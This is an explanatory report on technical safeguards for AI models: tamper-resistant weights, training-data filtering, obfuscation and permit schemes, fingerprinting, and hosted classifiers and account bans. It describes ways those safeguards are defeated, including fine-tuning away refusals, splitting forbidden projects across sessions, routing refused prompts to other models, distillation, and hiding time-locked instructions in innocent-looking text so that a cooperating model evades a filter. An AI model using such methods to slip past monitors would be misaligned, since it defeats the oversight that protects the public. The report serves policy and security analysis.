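The first part of the proof shows that, for a standard type of network with bounded inputs, any method that can raise the curvature without limit while preserving the answers must do so through the weight matrices, the tables of numbers that make up each layer. The second part shows that an attacker can reduce the largest stretching factor in any layer from *M* to *M*^(1/*k*), again without changing the answers, by making the model up to *k* times larger.

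This arithmetic favours the attacker. If *M* is a million, doubling the model's size cuts *M* to 1,000, and tripling it cuts *M* to 100. To bring *M* down to a workable level *W*, the attacker needs *k* to be at least log *M* / log *W*. A defender who squares *M* therefore only doubles the *k* the attacker needs.

In an experiment on a small chat model with 360 million weights, undoing SpecDef required a model about 4 times larger when α was 100,000 and 10 times larger when α was 10 million. With the larger α, the attack needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which many consumer graphics cards have, and each step took about three times as long.

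Rosati and colleagues apply the theorem to any method that protects a model by lengthening the training an attacker needs. It does not cover defences that work in other ways, and they suggest looking at secure hardware, forms of encryption that permit only certain computations, and ways of compiling a model that might hide a check inside it. Removing dangerous material before training also seems to fall outside the theorem, since computing time alone cannot supply the missing facts. Nor does the theorem address jailbreaks or attackers who train a new model on the protected model's answers.

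### Removing dangerous material before training

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them filtered out text related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages. The first searches every document for technical terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes any it rates as hazardous. Filtering takes less than 1% as much computing as training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list, more than 8% of the total.

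The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Someone can get 46% right by always picking the longest answer, so the team used 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and another 1,076 for which it rated each answer separately so that the model could not compare them. On this second set, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model in general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

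The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone equipped to run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They hope that finding good training material will be a bigger obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though nobody has yet measured how much of it an attacker would need.

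Rosati and colleagues included one of the filtered models in their own comparison, and it fared worse. These are the results from the harshest of their five conditions:

| Model | Correct answers before the attack | Average steps until the attack ended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama, 8 billion weights | 48% | 10 | Passed 60% |
| Llama with TAR | 29% | 66 | Passed 60% |
| Filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 41% | 126 | Passed 60% |
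| Llama with unlearning and SpecDef | 20% | 10 | Model collapsed |

The filtered model lasted longer than any of the earlier defences in that condition, but 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000. Part of the gap may come from differences in the questions. A model that starts at 41%, when blind guessing gives 25%, is probably already using shortcuts such as the length of the answers, and fine-tuning can teach it more of them. The original team had removed the questions most open to such shortcuts. The questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, and the 10,000-step figure is best read as the result of one set of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that other attacks might be more effective.

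Outsiders can test tamper resistance themselves, because anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards. Confirming what a developer filtered from the training data is harder. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but, as a precaution, held back their dataset of filtered material. The more precisely a developer documents what it removed, the more easily an attacker can find the missing material.

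A more basic weakness of filtering is that users can put the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and posed them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Suppressing the subject again after training prevented this, but only until an attacker fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together.

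O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. This is reasonable for a small model that mostly repeats the text it is given, but less reassuring for one that can explain a difficult paper to a novice or combine the findings of several.

The team also tried teaching models false facts about biological threats. This had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

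### Which dangers filtering suits

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has since tried filtering on a far larger model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model in October 2026, it said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as many tasks but still scored higher than its predecessor.

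The filter may have been applied too late in training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* mentions the removal of security material from the middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If the earlier and much larger stage kept its security material, the model still had plenty to learn from.

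Whether filtering works probably also depends on the type of danger. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. It does not seem to work for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Models that other researchers trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered models, and were not consistently harder to tamper with.

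Hacking draws on some specialist facts, but much of it consists of reading code closely, noticing mistakes and testing ideas, which are skills a good programming model also needs. Moonshot deliberately kept general coding skills. Filtering training data should therefore work best where the danger depends on obscure facts that a model cannot work out for itself, as in parts of virology, and worst where the model can rebuild the ability from skills its developer wants to keep. If so, filtering may become less effective as models get better at reasoning. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments cannot settle this, because the models they used were weaker than other open models of the same size.

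Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that frontier depends on what other developers release. Two months earlier, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had taken the opposite approach. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

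### How common and cheap removal has become

Z.ai at first planned to give only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, but its weights are now public. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model was released without meaningful safeguards against misuse. In their simulated tests, simple methods got past its refusals 64% and 92% of the time without changing the weights, and 100% of the time on a copy whose weights the researchers had altered. None of these attacks worked on the safeguarded versions of Anthropic's own models.

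The altered copy cost about $4,400 in computing, or about 2,200 hours on a single chip, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. It refused about 2%, 3% and 12% of the requests in three standard sets of harmful requests. It did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and scored only a few percent lower on some of the hacking tests.

That left a capable model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the original GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders, was 56. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that people who secure software can use the same abilities.

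Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* calls the finding unsurprising, because altered versions of open-weight models are already common on Hugging Face. That is a fair objection to the finding's novelty, but it supports the main point. The article also notes that GLM-5.3, as released, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. Tests on the original version therefore show very little about what people can do with the weights.

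Some models don't refuse dangerous requests even before anyone alters them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking and hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Z.ai can add protections to the version it hosts, but the weights that people download don't include them.

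Only one person has to remove a safeguard, because others can then download the altered model. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of such models, all free to download. The same holds for a filtered model once somebody has taught it the missing facts. A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to withstand the most capable person who is willing to share the result, even if the people who later use it have little skill. Those users still need the hardware. Tom's Hardware points out that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, which is more than a home computer has, but a group could rent a server that can do it.

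## Can a safeguard be hidden inside a program so that its user cannot remove it?

Developers of hardened open-weight models publish the weights and rely on making them hard to change. A developer could instead hide the weights and the safeguard together in a program that runs normally but from which nobody can extract either one. Users would have the whole system on their own machines, with the developer's restrictions still in force.

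### A check that anyone can delete

The simplest such program is the wrapper described earlier, which asks for a permit before it runs the model:

1. The user computes a hash of their question and sends it to the model's owner.
2. If the owner approves, they sign the hash with their private key and send back the signature, which serves as the permit.
3. The program on the user's machine checks the permit against the owner's public key.
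4. If the permit is valid, the program runs the model on the question. Otherwise it stops.

Nobody can forge a permit without the private key, or use a permit for one question on another. But anyone who holds the program can delete the third step and keep the working model.

Software publishers have struggled to stop users from removing copy protection since the first home computers. A game might check for the original disk, a serial number or a small device plugged into the machine. The processor then reaches an instruction that either lets the program continue or stops it, and someone who finds that instruction can change it so that the program always continues. One skilled person can then share the altered copy with everyone else.

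Publishers respond with obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but people cannot understand how. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual techniques, such as meaningless names, fake branches, encrypted data and an invented instruction set. Attackers can study the code without running it, or run it one instruction at a time and watch the computer's memory. Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to defeat any such scheme eventually. A delay may satisfy the publisher of a game that earns most of its money in the first weeks. It is much less useful for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because that help will still be dangerous a year later.

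### Why no method can hide every program

Cryptographers wanted obfuscation that would guarantee a program's secrets stay hidden rather than only delay their discovery. Ideally, someone holding an obfuscated program could run it on any input and see the output, but learn nothing more by studying the code. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues precisely defined this idea as virtual black-box obfuscation in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, and proved that no general method can achieve it.

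The definition compares two parties. One is an attacker *A*, who holds the obfuscated program *O*(*P*). The other is a simulator *S*, who can only submit inputs to the original program *P* and see the outputs. Each tries to answer a yes-or-no question about *P*. The obfuscator is secure if for every efficient *A* there is an efficient *S* such that, for every program *P*,

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S* with access to *P* = 1]| ≤ *μ*(|*P*|)

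where |*P*| is the size of the program and *μ* is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. In other words, having the code gives the attacker practically no advantage over the simulator.

The proof uses the fact that someone who has a program's code can feed it to another program. It starts with two secret strings, *a* and *b*, each *k* bits long. Program *C* outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and zeros otherwise. Program *D* takes another program as input, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b* and 0 if it isn't. An attacker who holds both programs, however well obfuscated, can run *D* on *C* and get 1, because obfuscation doesn't change what a program does. If *C* is replaced with a program that always outputs zeros, *D* outputs 0, so the attacker can tell the two cases apart.

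The simulator cannot do this because it has no code for *C* that it could give *D* as input, so it would have to guess one of the secret strings. If *k* is 128, making a billion guesses a second for the age of the universe would give it about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding *a*.

Barak and colleagues then merged *C* and *D* into a single program, with an extra input bit that selects which one to run, so that the attacker can run the program on itself. Circuits needed more work because they accept inputs of a fixed length, and an obfuscated circuit can be too long to serve as its own input. In the circuit version, *D* outputs an encrypted copy of *a* and performs one logical operation at a time on encrypted bits. The attacker can use *D* to evaluate *C* gate by gate without seeing *a*.

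The result rules out a universal obfuscator even if it can take unlimited time, can produce a program that is only usually correct, and needs to hide only a single bit. Barak and colleagues also constructed secure signature schemes for which any program that signs messages, however it is written, reveals the private key.

However, the theorem does not show that every program resists hiding. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and they left open whether useful kinds of program might be safe to obfuscate and whether a weaker definition of obfuscation might be achievable. A language model with a permit check may or may not be safe to obfuscate, and its developer cannot settle the question by pointing to a general-purpose obfuscator.

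### Programs that look alike

One of the weaker definitions is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, an iO method turns each into a new program, and no efficient test can reveal which of the two originals a new program came from.

An obfuscator with no time limit is easy to design, as *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains. It goes through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the original. Two originals of the same size that compute the same function therefore produce identical output. The search would take far too long for any realistic program, so cryptographers had to find an efficient method.

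The definition does not guarantee that any particular information stays hidden. If every program for some task reveals a secret, the obfuscated one will too. iO does provide a relative guarantee, which *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) attributes to Goldwasser and Rothblum. An efficient iO method is also a best possible obfuscator, meaning that any other program of similar size with the same behaviour would leak whatever the obfuscated version leaks about the original.

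iO can hide a model behind a permit check. Suppose the owner replaced the program's public key with a dud, a key that looks normal but has no valid permits. The program would never run the model, so it would behave exactly like a program of the same size with no model inside, and iO would make the two look alike. If nobody can tell the dud from the real key, then the real program also looks as if it contained no model to anyone without a permit.

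Cryptanalysts broke the early proposals for efficient iO, and nobody could base iO on well-studied assumptions, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2020). Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) finally did so in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. Their construction is secure if four assumptions about the difficulty of mathematical problems hold. One is LWE, the assumption that linear equations containing small random errors are hard to solve. Another concerns elliptic-curve groups and would fail against a large quantum computer. Lin (2021), in a talk under the same title, reduced the number of assumptions to three. iO therefore very probably exists, but these constructions are far too slow to use.

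### How far iO is from practical use

*Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (Apon, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes an attempt to obfuscate a program that only recognises one secret 16-bit input. On a rented machine with 32 processor cores, the obfuscation took about 7 hours and filled 31 gigabytes, although a complete table of the program's answers would have fitted into 8 kilobytes. Each evaluation of the obfuscated program took about 3 hours.

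The theory has improved much since then. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* traces one line of constructions in which the size of the result grew as about the eleventh power of the original formula's size, and later as the fifth power. Even at the fifth power, 1,000 gates become 10¹⁵, ignoring constant factors. More recent methods need only twice the original size plus a term that depends on the circuit's depth, its input length and the desired security level. That term could still be enormous for a large model.

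No known result requires obfuscated programs to be as large as they are today. Lu, Mazor and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that, under a standard assumption, an efficient method must add at least on the order of *s*/log *s* gates to a circuit with *s* gates. For a circuit with a trillion gates, that is a few percent if the constant factor is close to 1. Current methods add far more, so the bound leaves plenty of room for better ones.

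*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) reduces one of the worst bottlenecks in iO. Many constructions start from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of one chosen calculation on encrypted data and nothing else. Turning this into iO used to require a fresh round of encryption, nested inside the previous one, for every bit of input. *Diamond iO* replaces the nesting with matrix multiplication, which cuts the estimated time for this step by a factor of at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 followed by 35 zeros). The step now takes a negligible share of the total time, but the underlying decryption remains very slow. Suegami and colleagues still call iO "far from practical", and their scheme relies on a new assumption that cryptanalysts have had little time to test.

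The 2026 roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO*, a related project connected with the Ethereum Foundation, set a target of obfuscating programs with 64 or more bits of input by the third quarter of the year. It described this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, so a program limited to 64 bits of input could not read a signed permit. A one-page prompt is about 24,000 bits, and the program would also have to contain a model with billions of weights.

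Even if obfuscation were efficient and perfect, two problems would remain. First, if the hidden safeguard is a refusal and the program needs no permits, users can try jailbreaks offline as often as they like, and the developer can neither see the attempts nor repair the copies. Second, outsiders could not check whether the program contains the promised filter, or whether it also contains a backdoor. An auditor could check by repeating the obfuscation and comparing hashes, as with a reproducible build, but the developer would have to supply the random numbers used and the original program, which would give the auditor the unprotected model.

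### Permission for every answer

OML, which stands for open access, monetisable and loyal, is the most developed attempt to define what such a program should achieve for AI models. Open access means that anyone can download the model and run it locally, though Cheng and colleagues compare it to a compiled program, whose internal details stay hidden. Monetisable means that the owner can charge for each use. Loyal means that the model enforces the owner's rules before it produces an answer, so the owner does not have to sue afterwards.

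The owner publishes an altered version of a model *M*, called *M*ₒₘₗ, which takes a question *x* and a permit *p*. The user sends the owner *h*(*x*), a value tied to *x*, and receives a permit that works only for that question. Three numbers measure the alteration's quality. With a valid permit, the answer may differ from *M*'s by at most *ε*(utility). With an invalid permit, it must differ by more than *ε*(robust), which is larger than *ε*(utility). The altered model may take at most 1 + *ε*(overhead) times as long to run as *M*.

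The design suits payment better than safety. If *h*(*x*) conceals the question, as a cryptographic commitment does, the user keeps their privacy and the owner can count and charge for uses, but the owner signs without knowing whether the user asked for a cooking recipe or instructions for making a nerve agent. To refuse dangerous requests, the owner has to see the question or get some proof about its content.

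Cheng and colleagues define security through two games, and a scheme has to resist attacks in both. In the extraction game, the attacker tries to build the stand-alone copy described earlier, which needs no permits. An attacker who can do this by deleting the check wins. In the forgery game, an attacker with the same access leaves *M*ₒₘₗ unchanged and tries to produce a permit that makes it give a good answer to a new question. Stealing the owner's private key is one way to win this game.

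Of the three theorems, the one on unlimited attackers has a short proof. If the number of possible questions is finite, the attacker asks for a permit for each one and records the answers in a table, which replaces the model. If the number is infinite, the attacker fits a new model to the answers collected so far, and the new model's average error falls towards zero as the number of answers grows.

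Another theorem is that iO would be sufficient. The owner takes the program with the deletable check, changes it to output noise when the permit is invalid, and publishes an obfuscated version. The proof that permits cannot be forged is sound, because forging one would mean forging a digital signature. The proof that the check cannot be removed is less rigorous. The argument is that a method for removing the check from the published program would also have to work on an equivalent program whose check and model are too entangled to separate. iO does make the two programs hard to tell apart, but the existence of the inseparable one is assumed without proof. Specially designed signatures, such as ones that allow dud keys, might close this gap.

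The remaining theorem concerns attackers who obtain their answers legitimately. Let *d* measure how flexible the model's family is, meaning how wide a variety of functions its members can represent. An attacker who fits a model from that family to

*N* ≥ *C* · (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

randomly chosen authorised answers will, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, get a copy whose average squared error is at most *ε*. *C* is a constant. A copy with half the error takes up to four times as many answers, and one with a tenth of the error up to a hundred times as many.

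An owner who wants to prevent copying must therefore issue fewer permits than this. Even then, the model could still be copied, because the formula gives a number of answers that is sufficient for copying, and a clever attacker may need fewer. An attacker who starts from a capable open-weight model and wants to copy only one skill has much less to learn than one who starts from nothing. The theorem also ignores computing time, which in practice may protect the owner more than the number of permits does.

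### Ways to build it

Since nobody can use iO for a real model, Cheng and colleagues compare five substitutes:

| Construction | How it limits use | Extra computing | What its security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Weaves the permit check into the model's code | Negligible | Attackers giving up |
| Secure enclave | Checks the permit inside protected hardware | Moderate | The chip maker |
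| Fully homomorphic encryption | The owner decrypts only the answers they approve | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times | Hard mathematical problems |
| Melange | Protects a small core with an enclave or encryption and obfuscates the rest | Depends on the size of the core | All the methods it combines |
| OML 1.0 | Detects unlicensed services afterwards | Low | Fear of a financial penalty |

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The owner encrypts a model's weights and publishes them. The user runs the entire model on encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted answer. Decrypting the answer requires a key that only the owner holds, so the user cannot remove the safeguard by deleting a check from the program.

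If computing with encrypted weights took 1,000 times as long as usual, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take almost 3 hours. At 100,000 times, it would take more than 11 days. Many schemes also work only with whole numbers, so the owner has to round the weights, which can make the answers worse. The owner also needs evidence that each encrypted result is an answer, because a user could otherwise submit part of the encrypted weights for decryption. Because the owner decrypts every answer, the arrangement is neither private nor offline, and it resembles a hosted service in which the customer does the computing.

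Melange limits the overhead by protecting only part of the model. An attacker might strip the obfuscation from the outer part, but would still have to buy enough answers to train a replacement for the core. Cheng and colleagues calculate the cost of the attack as the price per answer times the number of answers, plus the cost of training. They argue that the owner can guarantee a minimum cost by choosing the price and the size of the core. That guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of how many answers an attacker needs, and here too a public model could reduce the number.

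### What happened to disguised weights

Several research groups have proposed schemes that need less computation and publish the weights in a disguised form. A well-known example, TaylorMLP (2024), replaces some of a model's weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of simple terms that approximates a more complicated function. The disguised model gives nearly the same answers but runs up to eight times more slowly, so a developer could give away the slow version and charge for the fast one. Its designers also said that nobody could feasibly fine-tune the released version. They supported their security claims with experiments and informal arguments but gave no proof.

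*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines security through three games and tests TaylorMLP against them. In the first, the attacker tries to recover the original weights. In the second, the attacker tries to produce the same answers with less computation than the released version requires. In the third, the attacker receives two original models trained on the same data and must identify which one the release came from. Under mild conditions, an attacker who can recover the weights can also win the other two games.

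Yang and colleagues tested TaylorMLP on six models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, and recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the weights it was supposed to protect to within 1% of their original values. Recovering the largest model's weights took less than 10 minutes on a desktop computer without a graphics chip. They estimated that renting a similar machine for that long would cost 22 cents.

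If a cipher is broken, its users can switch to another for future messages, but Yang and colleagues point out that a developer cannot protect copies of a model already released under a broken scheme. They recommend that designers state what they assume an attacker can do, base their security proof on a recognised hard problem, and invite attacks before anyone relies on the scheme.

Related designs keep a small part of the computation in a secure enclave and disguise the weights they send to an ordinary graphics chip. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that several prominent schemes of this type share a weakness that lets the device's owner build a close copy of the model. They proposed a stronger disguise, but tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim it is secure in general.

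### Catching violators with fingerprints

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, is designed to catch companies that offer a model to the public without paying for every use. It does not hide anything in the code or block any request. Before release, the owner fine-tunes the model to give particular responses to secret prompts. These prompt-response pairs, called fingerprints, are technically backdoors, which the owner plants to recognise the model later.

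A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, deposits money as security, and promises to get a permit for every query. Inspectors called provers pose as ordinary customers and send some of the secret prompts. If the service gives the fingerprint response and the company has no permit for that query, the company must have used the model without authorisation, and it loses its deposit.

If a host fails to get permits for a share *α* of its queries, and provers send *n* independent probes, the probability that every probe misses the violations is (1 − *α*)ⁿ. A host that cheats on 5% of its queries escapes detection by 100 probes with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A host that cheats on only 1% escapes 37% of the time, so catching small violations takes many more probes. With 1,024 probes, even a host that cheats on 1.4% of its queries has less than a one-in-a-million chance of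 escaping.

Each probe uses up a fingerprint, because a host that has seen the secret prompt can then block it. The number of fingerprints that fit into a model therefore limits the number of probes. Cheng and colleagues planted 1,024 fingerprints in Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, without much loss of the model's ability. They used ordinary-looking text as prompts, since a host could easily filter out random strings.

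Hosts can weaken the fingerprints without knowing what they are. Many services add standing instructions to each customer's question, for example to answer in a cheerful tone. With such instructions added, the basic version of Mistral 7B gave the right response to 62% of the secret prompts. Including similar instructions in the fingerprint training raised this to 99%, but lowered the model's average score on general tests from 0.55 to 0.46. The version trained to follow instructions improved from 47% to 98% with no drop in its test score.

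Further training disables some fingerprints too. After the team fine-tuned a model on 50,000 ordinary instructions, 712 of the 1,024 fingerprints still worked. If a prover does not know which ones survived, each probe works about 70% of the time, and the chance that the host that cheats on 5% of its queries goes undetected after 100 probes rises from 0.6% to about 3%.

A host with several differently marked copies of the model is harder to catch. It can run all of them and reply only when they agree, so a fingerprint that exists in a single copy never shows. Cheng and colleagues counter this by planting each fingerprint in many copies, in a pattern that lets provers narrow down which copies the host is using. For a group of up to *K* copies out of *N* in circulation, with a failure probability of *δ*, the number of fingerprints needed grows in proportion to

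(*K*² log *N* + *K*⁴ log *K*) · log(1/*δ*)

With a thousand copies in circulation and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 700 fingerprints for groups of three and more than 100,000 for groups of ten, if the constant of proportionality is 1. The model they tested could hold the number needed for groups of three, but not for groups of ten. They suggest licence terms and incentives could keep such groups small.

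All of this assumes a public service that provers can query. Someone who runs the model on a private computer has no customers, so no prover sends them a secret prompt. In the formula, *n* is zero and the probability of escape is 100%, however many of their queries are unauthorised. If they got the files from somebody else, they also haven't signed a licence or deposited any money. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that OML 1.0 provides openness and payment but not loyalty, for which they refer to research on tamper-resistant models. Fingerprints can help a developer collect fees from businesses, but they don't stop a person from using the model privately to get dangerous help.

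## How much control does a hosted closed system keep, and what can outsiders check?

A provider that never hands over its model can check every incoming question and outgoing answer, and it can change those checks at any time. It therefore has no need to hide anything inside the model.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model to look for security holes in a piece of software. At a large provider, the request passes through roughly six stages:

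| Stage | What the provider does | With a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Confirms that the account is valid and in a permitted region | Nobody needs an account |
| Input filter | Scans the question and may block it | The user can switch it off |
| Model | Refuses some requests because of its training | Fine-tuning can remove the refusals |
| Output filter | Scans the answer and may stop it | The user can switch it off |
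| Logging | Stores the exchange for a set time | The developer receives nothing |
| Later review | Searches the stored exchanges for patterns of misuse and bans accounts | The developer has nothing to search and nobody to ban |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the small classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content on one of its strongest models. When they block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them tends to unlock some of those requests rather than dangerous ones. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study successful jailbreaks.

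Hosting also solves the problem of patching a restrictive safeguard, because users can't keep the old version once the developer replaces it. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. However, the new classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

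### What the bans show

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of later review. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for a project in which a military institute would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, which they could not have learned from the blocked message alone.

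Other cases show what the classifiers block and what they allow. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Another user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two projects on venoms and toxins were also largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts studying new compounds that might just as well become painkillers as weapons.

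These cases are good evidence that monitoring catches some misuse, including misuse that a filter alone would have missed, but they don't show how much it misses. Anthropic could have published the same five cases whether it had caught five projects out of six or five out of six hundred. The 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 don't show this either, because the number would rise if detection improved or if misuse became more common. A provider could estimate its detection rate by planting a known number of test accounts, but the estimate would only hold for misuse that resembled the tests. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's account of the cases, since it withheld the names of the institutions, countries and pathogens.

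### Ways round a hosted safeguard

Users can't delete a hosted system's safeguards, but they can still get around them. After Anthropic banned the platform in the chikungunya case, its operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions registered to new identities. The platform's customers reached Claude partly through services that store no data, which left investigators with less to review. Its developer also added a function that took prompts Claude would refuse and sent them to more permissive models.

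Users can also split up a forbidden project. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The filters blocked many of the group's requests, but the group spread its work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that works offline, so banning it from Claude could not take back everything it had gained.

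Distillation, which means training one model on many of another model's answers, copies abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects, so a filter for dangerous topics would let most of those answers through. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has an interest in publicising the campaign, but distillation is a standard method and the underlying risk does not depend on who uses it.

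A thief who copies the weights can bypass every safeguard. Accounts, filters and logs belong to the service, so the stolen model retains only its trained refusals, which the thief can remove by fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore lists weight security as a separate safeguard. Everything else in the table above depends on it, and a provider cannot undo a theft by patching or withdrawing the service.

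### Why a small filter can miss what a large model understands

Filters have to use little compute, because they run on every request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that the resulting gap in computing power between filter and model can make reliable filtering impossible. They consider a filter that can query a model during its own training but never has access to the model's weights. The filter must pass innocent prompts, block those that lead to harmful answers, and run faster than the model. A filter with equal computing power could replace the model, and then somebody would have to make sure that the filter was safe.

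The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. A puzzle takes little time to create but a long time to solve, even for someone with many computers. To create one, multiply two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *N*, and publish *N* together with a number *t*. The solution is

2^(2^*t*) mod *N*

A solver who knows only *N* has to start with 2 and square it *t* times, and each squaring needs the result of the one before. The creator knows *p* and *q*, so can first replace the enormous exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *t* is a billion and *N* has 2,048 bits, the solver needs a billion squarings and the creator needs a few thousand multiplications.

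An attacker can use such a puzzle to lock a harmful instruction and hide both in ordinary-looking text. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing a random number to choose the next word. The attacker replaces those random numbers with the puzzle and the locked instruction, which look just as random, so the resulting text reads like an innocent prompt. A model built for the purpose recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model has no time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. This works only if there are many possible innocent prompts, since otherwise the text has no room for a hidden message.

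Two variants defeat even a filter that can run for any polynomial amount of time. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. In the other, the attacker uses the model's public key, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption is secure. Both require a model that actively cooperates with the attacker.

Ball and colleagues' theorem on outputs shows that for every model there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. But the theorem only covers harm that is hard to recognise from the answer, as in their example of a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds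 of customer. If anyone can see that an answer is harmful, as with a plainly written recipe for a bomb, an output filter is easy to build and the theorem does not apply.

These are all worst-case results. They prove that some model exists for which filters fail, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct is contrived. No provider would knowingly train a model to solve puzzles hidden in prompts, and the theorems do not establish how often a given filter fails on a given model. They also cover only filters that run outside the model. A provider has the weights and can monitor the model's internal activity while it answers, which may reveal an instruction hidden in the text.

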